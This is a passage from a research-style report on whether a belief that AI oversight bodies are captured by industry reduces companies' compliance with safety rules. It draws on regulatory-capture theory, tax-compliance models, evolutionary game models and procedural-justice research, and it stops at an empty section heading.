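# Perceived capture of AI oversight and compliance with safety rules

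## Legitimacy, capture and who oversees AI

Companies that build advanced AI systems work under a growing set of safety rules, some legally required and many voluntary. In this report, "oversight bodies" are the regulators, government institutes, outside evaluators and auditors that check whether companies follow these rules. Perceived capture is the belief that such a body serves an interested party, usually the industry it oversees, whether or not it does.

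The hypothesis is that AI becomes less safe when people believe its oversight has been captured. If AI companies, their developers and their users think an oversight body works for someone else, they follow its rules less willingly and look harder for ways around them. Oversight then becomes weaker or harsher, which lowers trust further. This loop is a legitimacy spiral. Researchers have tested little of it directly on AI. Most of the evidence concerns taxpayers, police, trade controls and laboratory games, and applying it to AI requires some care with terms.

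### Legitimacy and compliance

Legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to an authority, that it has a right to their obedience. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes this definition from Max Weber and David Beetham and distinguishes legitimacy from how well the authority performs. In Abiri's example, social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak, but the public still doubted that a few firms had the right to set the rules of speech. Abiri writes mainly about the power of AI systems over the public, but the definition applies equally well to the power of overseers over labs. A government institute has legitimacy with a lab's engineers if they accept its right to run a test, even when they think the test is useless.

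Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority makes decisions and treats people, rather than in the outcome. Abiri draws here on the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority listens to them, stays neutral, treats them with respect and explains its decisions. An evaluator practises procedural justice when it lets a lab respond to the draft findings and runs the same tests on the lab's rivals, even if the lab's model fails.

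Voluntary and enforced compliance can look the same from outside. Voluntary compliance means following a rule because one accepts it or its author, even where a breach would go unpunished, as when an engineer reports a dangerous capability that no outsider would have found. Enforced compliance means following a rule because one expects a breach to be detected and punished. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that responsible AI staff inside companies often cite regulatory risk to win investment for their work, and that this argument works best in firms that already have strong legal departments.

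Gaming a rule means satisfying its wording or measurement while defeating its purpose. A lab games a safety test if it trains a model to refuse the published test questions but not the same requests phrased differently. Paperwork requirements can be gamed too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where practitioners ranked regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They rated human oversight and logging highly because these help users or developers, and rated technical documentation low because they saw it as mostly for auditors and regulators. The paper infers that developers will treat such documentation as box-ticking. This evidence is only suggestive, since the ranking doesn't show what anyone later filed. Still, the practitioners considered, unprompted, who benefits from a requirement, and people who perceive oversight as captured would answer that it benefits whoever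 captured it.

Evasion means covertly breaking a rule. For example, a lab evades a legal duty to report serious incidents if it hides one.

### Capture, shown and presumed

The modern theory of capture goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on the article, note that it never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler, a Chicago economist, treated regulation as something industries acquire. He argued that an industry can seek four benefits from the state's unique power to coerce: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, control over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Industries usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that take a share of the money. The rest of the community loses more than the industry gains, but voters cannot hold a ballot on every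 quota, and each loses too little to make a fight worthwhile. Regulation is therefore, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit".

Stigler's evidence was that rules matched the interests of the groups they affected. In the early 1930s, for example, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks across 48 states.

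Later economists modelled how special interests influence regulators. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed models of the revolving door (officials who move to and from industry jobs), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. It defined capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. The choice of definition matters because almost any successful lobbying counts as capture under the broad one.

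Dal Bó also found little empirical evidence on capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a standard of proof for it. They define capture as the consistent or repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They argue that anyone alleging capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought this shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that an industry gains from a rule proves very little, because every regulation redistributes income and someone always gains.

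Suppose that Congress required a licence for frontier models (the most capable of the day), and that the largest labs supported the law while small ones could not afford to comply. This pattern would be strong evidence of capture on Stigler's approach, but only a reason to investigate on Carpenter and Moss's. The investigator would still have to argue that the public interest called for a lighter rule, and then show that the large labs' actions led to the heavier one.

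They concede that intent is hard to document, so their standard will miss some real capture, but they consider over-diagnosis the more common error. They also object to the inference that captured regulation should be abolished, so they grade capture by its effect. If a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture adds a loss C, then in the simplest case capture is weak while B − K − C is above zero, because the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong once it falls below zero. With B at 10 and K at 4, the regulation is worth repairing if the loss is 3 but not if it is 7. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They add two kinds of capture that are missing from Stigler's account of entry barriers. Corrosive capture is industry pressure to loosen or remove rules. In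 cultural capture, officials absorb the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that they serve the public by acting on it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than any official. Its main case is California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. But Dickinson also says that the law expanded users' rights and that nobody need have acted in bad faith, which makes it weak capture at most by Carpenter and Moss's grading. Dickinson opposes new technology statutes in general, so the argument leaps from evidence of capture to opposing regulation, as Carpenter and Moss warn against doing. Regulators may also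 depend on industry knowledge without being captured. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that in complex fields an honest regulator's decisions may seem to favour industry because the regulator needs information that only industry has. If so, AI oversight would attract suspicion of capture even where there was none.

Actual and perceived capture therefore don't always coincide. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes, may have been both captured and seen as captured. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closest to a full demonstration of capture, though they still find gaps in the proof, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that such agencies generally favoured the firms they regulated. The Interstate Commerce Commission is a possible case of capture that the public didn't suspect. In 1892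 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new commission because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". This was an interested party's forecast and doesn't prove what the commission did. The Federal Radio Commission may have been wrongly suspected of capture. Scholars long blamed incumbent broadcasters for its refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, but the historical study in Moss and Carpenter's volume found essentially no evidence for this, and found that listeners and manufacturers had also backed the decision.

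| | Observers believe the body is captured | Observers do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Captured** | Accurate distrust: the Civil Aeronautics Board by 1975, on the best available evidence | Misplaced trust: the railroad commission that Olney hoped for |
| **Not captured** | Mistaken distrust: the Federal Radio Commission, as later scholars saw it | Warranted trust |

The spiral hypothesis concerns cases where people believe the overseer is captured. If it is right, an honest overseer suspected of capture loses cooperation just as a captured one does, and reforms that nobody notices will not restore it. Misplaced trust in a captured overseer creates a different danger, because companies then willingly comply with rules that protect no one.

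The effect of believing that oversight is captured also depends on who believes it. A lab that has captured its regulator has little reason to resent the capture. Resentment should come from smaller competitors, foreign developers, users, and perhaps the lab's own safety staff. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than the industry can capture a regulator, so a large lab may also suspect that an overseer serves a rival, an activist group or a political party.

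### The links of the spiral

The spiral depends on every one of its links holding. The first is that people who come to believe an overseer is captured will follow its rules less, even if the rules and penalties stay the same. A survey in which distrustful developers admitted to cutting more corners would not establish this, because people who break a rule have a motive to say the overseer is captured. A better study would measure belief before behaviour and, ideally, randomise who learns of the overseer's conflicts of interest. It would then track whether developers report incidents, file documents and produce test results that hold up when someone else reruns the test.

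When compliance falls, the overseer may receive fewer reports and less access, and so know less and do less. It may instead respond with more inspections, larger fines and demands for data. To confirm that falling compliance caused either response, researchers would need a case where the overseer's access, budget or penalties changed after the fall, and where an election or a public disaster does not explain the change equally well.

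The step from that response back to belief is the least certain. A weakened overseer looks ineffective and a harsh one can look partisan, so either might deepen distrust. But a heavy fine on the company widely seen as the regulator's favourite would be evidence against capture, and might restore some trust. Interviewing the same people before and after a change in enforcement, along with similar people it did not affect, could show whether the change strengthened or weakened belief in capture, which general polling cannot do. Carpenter and Moss find it understandable that belief in capture weakens public trust, and cite a long decline in American trust in the federal government to below 20%, but the decline alone does not show what caused it.

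Even if every link in the loop holds, the loop might fade. Suppose each pass causes a further loss of trust equal to r times the previous loss. If r is below one, the total loss is the initial loss multiplied by 1/(1 − r), so when r is one half, the total is twice the initial loss. The total grows without limit only if r is one or more. Formal models examine this threshold more closely.

### Who oversees AI in December 2026

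The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. For now, the federal system relies on voluntary commitments, public promises that companies can break without legal penalty. Six companies promised outside audits in one such commitment, the White House accord of September 2026, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

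An executive order of June 2026 set up a way for national security agencies to see the most cyber-capable models before release. Companies take part by choice, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues nevertheless write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies treat a nominal request as a requirement, and outsiders cannot tell whether their cooperation is voluntary or enforced.

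States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Fines can reach a million dollars per violation. The law's future has depended on Congress. A bipartisan House draft in June would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), whereas none of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws. SB 53 still relies on candour, because each company writes its own framework and the state usually learns of an incident inside a lab only if the lab or someone who works there reports it.

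In the European Union, the duties are set by law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. A July 2025 code of practice explains how to comply with both articles. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board assessed the code as adequate. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but the Act still binds them. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine model providers from August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents and access, but it has to know what to ask for, and much of what it knows comes from the providers' own risk assessments.

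Government institutes do much of the technical testing. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute, in the science ministry. Both test models by agreement with the developers, and neither has a general legal power to make a lab hand one over. The lab therefore decides how early the testers see a model, whether they can study it with its safeguards off, and how much they learn about its training. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the American bills, would make some of this access a legal requirement by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

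Private evaluators have even less leverage. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, works with labs by agreement, and a lab that dislikes its findings can give it less access next time. Third-party auditors, which are private firms or non-profits that check a company against a set standard, usually also depend on that company for their fee.

These oversight bodies all need lab employees to report problems. A test covers only the model that the company supplies, on the days it allows, and an employee may know that a different version behaved worse. Legal protection makes reporting this less risky, but it cannot convince the employee that the report will reach someone who wants to act on it.

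## Models of how distrust spreads non-compliance

Most models of distrust and compliance come from research on tax, where a state collects from millions of people and can audit only a few. These models all predict that people comply less with an authority they distrust. They differ on how a drop in compliance spreads from one person to the next, and only a mathematical model can distinguish a drop that fades from one that causes further drops.

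### Complying as long as others do

The political scientist Margaret Levi calls compliance quasi-voluntary when people obey the law out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. It is not fully voluntary because the state can still punish those it catches breaking the law. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), Levi argues that a government earns this confidence by keeping its promises, deciding fairly, and showing that it can and will punish free-riders.

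Distrust can spread through worry about free-riders. In Levi's scheme, people who think a government untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only when coerced. People who think it trustworthy comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too, and those who also think it legitimate comply without coercion or assurance about others. Suppose a safety rule delays every new AI model by six weeks for testing. A lab that rejects the overseer runs the tests only if it expects an inspection. A lab that merely trusts the overseer runs them as long as it believes its rivals must wait too. A lab that also accepts the overseer's right to set the rule runs them regardless.

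A lab that complies only because it trusts the overseer will stop if it comes to believe that the overseer quietly excuses a favoured rival, even if it considers the testers competent, the rule sensible and its own treatment fair. Other labs then have one more free-rider to worry about. People do seem to respond to whether others cooperate. *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, a book chapter, describes "conditional cooperators" who contribute more to a group when they learn that other members cooperate.

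Levi's historical cases show how hard it is to tell distrust apart from doubts about legitimacy. Francophone Canadians volunteered for the world wars in much smaller numbers than anglophones. They thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared being given orders in a language some of them did not speak. They also believed the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. The first two complaints concern trust and the third concerns legitimacy, but all three lead to the same refusal. Levi concedes that varying these beliefs experimentally would be overwhelmingly difficult, and adds that people sometimes fail to comply out of greed, laziness or ignorance.

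Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, argue that trustworthy government and procedural justice create a sense of obligation, which produces compliance. Levi later described a "virtuous circle" in which compliance, in turn, gives the government more capacity to serve people well. The circle can also run in reverse, and Levi and colleagues cite studies of Eastern Europe and East Asia where corruption and non-compliance sustained each other. But the account doesn't specify rates, so each round could do more damage than the last, or less.

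### The slippery slope

Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008), in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, added the strength of the authority as a factor. Their "slippery slope" framework has two axes, power and trust. Power is how well taxpayers think the authority can detect and punish evasion. Trust is the general opinion that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. Compliance is lowest when both are low. More power raises enforced compliance and more trust raises voluntary compliance, both with diminishing returns.

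Trust and power can also substitute for each other. Trust matters most when the authority has little power, and would not matter at all if the authority could force everyone to comply. If the framework carries over to AI, the belief that an oversight body is captured should reduce cooperation more if that body is the American or British testing institute than if it is the European Commission, which has legal powers that the institutes lack.

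But power and trust also affect each other. Citizens who trust an authority help it, for example by reporting corporate tax fraud, so a loss of trust also reduces its power. Kirchler and colleagues describe how a downward spiral might follow. Once trust has fallen, taxpayers take a routine audit as a sign of suspicion and feel entitled to hide more. The authority then audits more thoroughly to find what is hidden, and taxpayers take the extra scrutiny as proof of unfairness. An upward spiral is also possible, but Kirchler and colleagues think it is much harder to start because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

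The framework also allows for the opposite response. Honest taxpayers may trust an authority more when it audits harder, because they see it catching cheats. Fines can reassure people or anger them, depending on whether they seem proportionate. Kirchler and colleagues use this flexibility to explain why earlier studies found inconsistent effects of audits and fines. But it also makes almost any result fit the framework unless researchers measure trust before the authority acts. Later laboratory experiments addressed this problem by assigning levels of trust and power in advance.

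Kirchler and colleagues seem to overstate how unstable compliance is. They hold that high compliance is stable only at maximum power or maximum trust, neither of which is attainable, and that a "downward pull" operates everywhere else. Yet they also report that the vast majority of citizens are willing to pay tax. If the pull exists, something in ordinary tax systems must usually offset it, and they do not identify what.

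### Resisting the overseer and playing games with it

People can stop cooperating in different ways. Valerie Braithwaite, a psychologist who worked for years with the Australian tax office, studied the "motivational postures" that people adopt towards an authority. Her paper *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities* lists five: commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. Committed people believe in the system, while those who capitulate merely go along with it. Resisters object to how the authority behaves. The disengaged keep their distance from it, and game players treat its rules as things to bend for their own ends.

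*Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (Braithwaite, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of defiance in these postures, resistant and dismissive. People who are resistant want to change how an authority uses its power, and a fairer authority could win them back. People who are dismissive deny that the authority should have the power at all. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Tan and Braithwaite, 2018), a study of small businesses in New Zealand, connects game playing and disengagement with dismissive defiance. It concludes that fair treatment can reduce resistance but that deeper defiance is "not easily managed", so authorities should act before it sets in.

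An AI lab that resists might complain about the evaluators' methods, challenge a finding or lobby for a different rule. These objections are inconvenient for the overseer, but they show what is wrong. A game-playing lab would have a better-looking record than a resisting one, so an overseer that counted only filings and test scores could miss a collapse in trust.

Perceived capture could produce either response. A lab that suspects one official of favouring a former employer can ask for that official's removal, but it has little reason to ask for better procedures if it sees the whole body as controlled by a rival. People may also move from the narrower grievance to the wider one. Braithwaite's example is a 2005 television interview in which an Australian Muslim cleric began by affirming Australian law while criticising pre-dawn police raids, and by the end described injustice as a sickness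 that could destroy a society. The example is weak evidence for a general process, since the interviewer was pressing for an explanation of terrorism and the cleric was presumably describing other people's anger.

The survey evidence is larger but is weak on cause and effect. *Taxation Threat, Motivational Postures, and Responsive Regulation* (Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, 2007) compared 3,253 randomly selected Australian taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax authority. As one would expect, the people in conflict felt more oppressed and more inclined to take control. But they also scored higher on "thinking morally", so calculation had not simply replaced conscience among them. This comparison cannot show whether conflict made people feel oppressed or whether people who felt oppressed were more likely to get into conflict.

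### Why evasion can outlast its cause

In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson built a mathematical model of how evasion changes over time to explain evasion during and after Britain's poll tax of 1990, which many people thought unfair. In the model, each person either pays or evades.

Someone who pays loses the amount of the tax, *x*. Someone who evades expects to lose *m* in penalties and also pays a price in conscience. That price is *i* for the average person, plus a personal difference *v*, which is positive for the scrupulous and negative for the careless. People also care about their reputation. Let Δ be the reputational advantage of paying over evading, and μ the weight that people give to it. A person evades when the tax costs more than all the drawbacks of evasion together:

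x > m + i + v + μΔ

Rearranged, this means that a person evades when *v* is below M − μΔ, where M = x − m − i is the average person's net gain from evading, leaving reputation aside. Let G(z) be the share of people whose *v* is below any given number z. The share of people who evade in period t, written λ(t), is then

λ(t) = G(M − μΔ(λ(t−1)))

Δ depends on λ(t−1), the share who evaded in the previous period, because audits and court cases take time and people learn late what others did. For an AI developer, *x* might be the cost of a required safety test, *m* the expected penalty for skipping it, and *i* the average developer's reluctance to break the rule, which perceived capture would lower.

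Evasion encourages more evasion by shrinking Δ in two ways. First, an evader who is found out looks exceptionally dishonest when evasion is rare, and this stigma weakens as more people evade. Second, a clean record becomes less convincing, so honest people get less credit for being honest. If half of all evaders escape notice, then when 3% of people evade, about 1.5% of those with clean records are evaders, and when 13% evade, about 7% are.

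In a steady state, evasion stays the same from one period to the next. Call this level λ*. Near it, each period's deviation is roughly a fixed multiple of the last:

λ(t) − λ* ≈ α × [λ(t−1) − λ*], where α = −μ × Δ′ × g

Here Δ′ is the rate at which the reputational advantage changes as evasion rises, and g measures how many people are nearly indifferent between paying and evading. Δ′ is negative, so α is positive, and α is larger when people care more about reputation, when the reputational advantage shrinks faster as evasion rises, and when more people are nearly indifferent.

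Suppose an unfair rule lowers *i* for one period and raises evasion by β percentage points, and *i* then recovers completely. After t more periods, evasion is still β × α^t points above normal. If normal evasion is 3%, β is 10 and α is 0.6, evasion jumps to 13% and then falls to 9%, 6.6% and 5.2% over the next three periods. It stays above normal after *i* recovers because each person is responding to what others did before. Summed across all periods, the excess evasion is 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25 percentage points, and 15 of those come after the first period.

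The loss of conscience caused by perceived capture may persist. If it added 10 percentage points to evasion in every period, evasion would climb from 13% to 19%, then to 22.6%, and level off near 28%, because each rise would be only six-tenths of the one before. This is much worse than a one-time loss, whose effect would fade.

### What would turn the echo into a spiral

Besley and colleagues assume that α is between −1 and 1, which guarantees that shocks die out, rather than deriving the fading from psychology. Their model also has only one feedback, from other people's evasion to the value of a good reputation. Evasion never changes anyone's opinion of the authority, so conscience recovers fully once the unfair rule is gone.

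A legitimacy spiral needs a second feedback, in which non-compliance damages belief in the overseer. For example, labs might see rivals getting away with breaches and conclude that the overseer is protecting those rivals. The following extension of the model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose that each extra percentage point of evasion lowers *i* in the next period by κ. The new multiplier is then α + gκ, because this loss of conscience also pushes people who were near the tipping point into evading. If gκ is 0.5, the multiplier rises from 0.6 to 1.1, and the 10-point deviation grows to 11 points in the next period and 12.1 in the one after.

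| Periods after the shock | Peer feedback only (multiplier 0.6) | With loss of belief in the overseer (multiplier 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 9% | 14% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 16.3% |

With a peer effect of 0.6, the second feedback has to exceed 0.4 to produce a spiral. A weaker feedback still does harm because it makes the shock fade more slowly. With a multiplier of 0.9, nearly three-quarters of the shock remains after three periods. Early data would also make it hard to distinguish a multiplier of 0.9 from one of 1.1, since after one period a 10-point shock would become 9 points in the first case and 11 in the second.

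The calculation holds only near the steady state. If *v* follows a normal distribution, about three times as many people are near the tipping point at 13% evasion as at 3%, so growth could speed up at first. It must eventually stop, because the share of evaders cannot exceed 100% and belief in the overseer has a floor. Once most people who were close to evading have done so, each further loss of belief leads fewer people to evade. Above 50% evasion, the reputational effect may reverse, because honesty becomes rare enough to earn special credit. Raising penalties as evasion spreads also lowers the multiplier, unless people see the penalties as further evidence of bias. A spiral therefore probably ends in a new steady state with high evasion.

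The model also assumes a very large population, which fits taxpayers and perhaps users and small developers, but fits the leading AI labs poorly. If a rule applies to only six companies, one defection raises the non-compliance rate by 17 percentage points, and the others may know which company defected and why. They could respond far more or less strongly than a smooth curve would predict.

### When the overseer also has a choice

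The tax model represents the authority as little more than an expected penalty. Evolutionary game models also let the overseer choose a strategy. Members of each group copy the strategies of more successful members of the same group, so the models don't need to assume that anyone is perfectly rational or fully informed.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three such groups. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or avoid it. Developers either pay for safety or skip it. Regulators either pay for proper enforcement or cut corners. Safety is profitable for developers only when

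(share of users who trust) × (share of regulators who enforce) > safety cost ÷ penalty

Developers suffer the penalty only when someone has adopted their product, so enforcement has less effect when fewer users trust the system. With the paper's values of 0.5 for the safety cost and 1.5 for the penalty, the expected penalty exceeds the safety cost only if the share of users who trust the system, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, is more than one-third. If 60% of users trust the system, at least 56% of regulators must enforce.

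In the basic version, regulators never learn to enforce, because they receive the same funding either way and always do better by avoiding the cost of enforcement. Raising the penalty on developers doesn't change this. If unsafe AI is still slightly better for users than no AI, everyone ends up using unsafe AI. If unsafe AI is harmful, the result is no trust, no enforcement and no safe development. That outcome is stable, so a small recovery in trust would die out. It closely resembles the low point of a legitimacy spiral, but regulators' incentives produce it even if nobody suspects them of capture.

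Alalawi and colleagues then rewarded regulators in their model for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, this produced cycles in which enforcement made developers safe, regulators had nobody left to catch and stopped enforcing, and unsafe development returned. In other simulations, which started with different shares of trusting users and of compliant developers and regulators, trust never took hold.

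The more promising version gave users information about regulators. Users adopted an AI system only if its regulator had a good reputation, and regulators earned funding only when users adopted the system. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which applies the same game to language-model agents, suggests that this funding could come from a tax on AI sales or from governments spending more on regulation as AI use grows. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, users' caution led to good enforcement, safe AI and widespread trust. With an enforcement cost of 5, users' caution did not produce these results, because even a trusted regulator lost money by enforcing.

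Distrust is useful here because it punishes bad regulators. But the model assumes that reputations are public and accurate, which is exactly what perceived capture calls into question. A simple extension, again only an illustration, shows what happens if users make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that they recognise a regulator that enforces, and *s* the probability that they mistake one that doesn't for a good one. If all developers are safe and all users rely on reputation, enforcement pays only when

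funding × (q − s) > enforcement cost

With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, enforcement is worthwhile only if *q* − *s* exceeds one-eighth. Enforcement brings in no extra funding if users think every regulator is captured, because *q* and *s* are then both zero, or if they trust every regulator, because both are then one. In this model, a general campaign to raise trust in AI oversight would therefore not help, but better evidence about which overseers do their job would.

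Third-party auditors raise a similar problem because they have their own profits to consider. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a "regulatory market", where the government licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to hire one. High-quality regulators spend more and often detect unsafe work, while low-quality ones detect none. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others check their regulator first and develop safely only if it is high-quality.

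Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails with those watchful companies, because a good regulator deters them and so has nobody to catch. It loses 1 on its investment while a bad regulator breaks even, so regulators learn to be bad. Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if the government later discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator of watchful companies earns 0.2 and a bad one earns nothing. Regulators mostly learn to be good, although some still grow complacent after companies have been safe for a while. The scheme also depends on the government being able to find what regulators missed, so public distrust of the government could undermine it.

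Developers in these games comply only when they expect to gain from it, not out of a sense of obligation, so beliefs about capture can affect them only through the penalties they expect. Deterrence weakens if a company thinks it controls its regulator, because it expects to escape punishment. Deterrence can weaken just as much if the company thinks a rival controls the regulator, because it may then expect punishment whatever it does. For example, if it expects to lose 10 for breaking a rule and 8 even if it follows the rule, compliance saves it only 2, so it will not spend 3 on safety to comply.

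*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust as something users build up and lose over repeated encounters with a developer. Trusting means checking less often, whether users check an AI system's answers or how regulators audited it. The long-run result is one of three patterns: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, or safe AI that many people use. Safe AI becomes widely used only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety and the burden of checking is low enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. If users stop checking entirely, developers have an incentive to skimp on safety.

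In one strategy that Bashir and colleagues study, users check every round until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally. If they need three safe rounds and then check 10% of the time, they make about 13 checks in 100 rounds instead of 100. In the opposite strategy, users stop using the product after several unsafe rounds and check it just as rarely. If the developer then reformed, these users would take ten rounds on average to notice. More frequent checks would shorten the delay, but they are practical only if checking takes little effort.

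## Surveys, interviews and police trials on fair treatment and compliance

The models above assume that people's opinion of an authority changes how they behave. Psychologists and criminologists have tried to measure this effect, mostly by studying the police. Their measures of procedural justice usually cover voice (a chance to give one's side), respect, neutrality and trustworthy motives. Someone who believes that an overseer is captured thinks it lacks neutrality and trustworthy motives, even if it listens to people and treats them with respect.

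### The Chicago panel

Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) examined whether people obey because they fear punishment or because they think they should. In spring 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. The interviewers asked residents how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether they thought the offences were wrong, and how obliged they felt to obey the authorities.

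*Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of Tyler's book, reports that personal morality and the perceived legitimacy of authorities were the main influences on people's decisions to comply. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than morals. To find out what shaped views of legitimacy, Tyler studied people who had a personal stake in their dealings with the police or courts, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Those views depended heavily on whether the procedure had been fair, and people judged its fairness largely by things other than the result, such as whether they could speak.

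Interviewing people twice is better than interviewing them once because it shows whose opinions changed after an encounter. But Hamilton warned that Tyler's causal models were theories that fitted the data, and that other models might fit just as well. The repeat-interview results came from the smallest samples and most needed replication. Tyler also had to rely on people's own reports of their offences.

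Later surveys mostly supported Tyler's findings. *Procedural Justice in Policing*, a review chapter, lists similar results from Australia, China, England, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea. By 2019, researchers had pooled 196 effect sizes from 64 studies. People who thought procedures were fair tended to think the authority legitimate, and people who thought it legitimate tended to comply. Both links held when the analysis was limited to studies that followed people over time. The direct link between fairness and compliance was weak and did not hold in those studies, so if fair treatment affects compliance, it probably does so through legitimacy. Results varied widely between studies, and one group of studies showed modest signs of publication bias.

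### What the surveys leave open

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that none of this established cause and effect. Causation might run the other way. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* that people who already accept an authority may judge its conduct more kindly, and people who already obey the law may think better of both its fairness and its legitimacy. A third factor could also produce the whole pattern. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, gives the example of people who learn early in life to value social order, and who then both view the police favourably and obey.

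Interviewing the same people over time helps with the first problem but not with the third factor, since a lasting trait would affect every round of interviews. A survey of AI developers would have the same difficulty. An engineer who dislikes regulation in general may both suspect the overseer of favouritism and cut corners on its tests, and would keep cutting corners even if the suspicion went away.

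In their 2020 update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep say they think people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbourhood and family, so one courteous officer can change little. They also doubt that fair policing would reduce violence and theft, because people accept the laws against these whatever they think of the police. These objections matter more to them than the shortage of randomised trials.

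This second argument applies less well to AI. Almost everyone thinks robbery is wrong, whether or not they respect the police, but a duty to file a safety framework in a particular form has no such independent support. Developers may follow it only because they respect or fear the body that wrote it. The argument about lifetimes is harder to transfer. AI oversight bodies are too new for anyone to have grown up distrusting them, though people may judge them by what they already believe about governments and large technology companies.

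Thacher adds that the surveys may not have measured what they were meant to. One influential questionnaire tested fair outcomes by asking whether minority residents got worse service, and fair procedure by asking whether the police treated everyone equally. Other researchers then checked which questions people answered alike. One question, meant to measure neutrality, asked about officers deciding on personal feelings, and people answered it more like the questions about outcomes. If the surveys did confuse the two, it is hard to interpret the claim that people care more about procedure than results. This matters especially for perceived capture, because it combines a complaint that the overseer isn't neutral with a complaint that the wrong party wins.

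Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in other fields, such as workplaces, supported the theory, and that reformers had enough evidence to proceed. According to Thacher, Tyler did not dispute that direct causal evidence from policing was scarce, so the disagreement was mainly about what to tell policymakers in the meantime. The case for proceeding also rests on the limits of deterrence. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, argue that threats of punishment have small effects, which depend more on the certainty of being caught than on the severity of the penalty, and that this certainty requires constant, expensive surveillance. They want authorities to use legitimacy to supplement deterrence, not replace it.

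### Trials at the roadside

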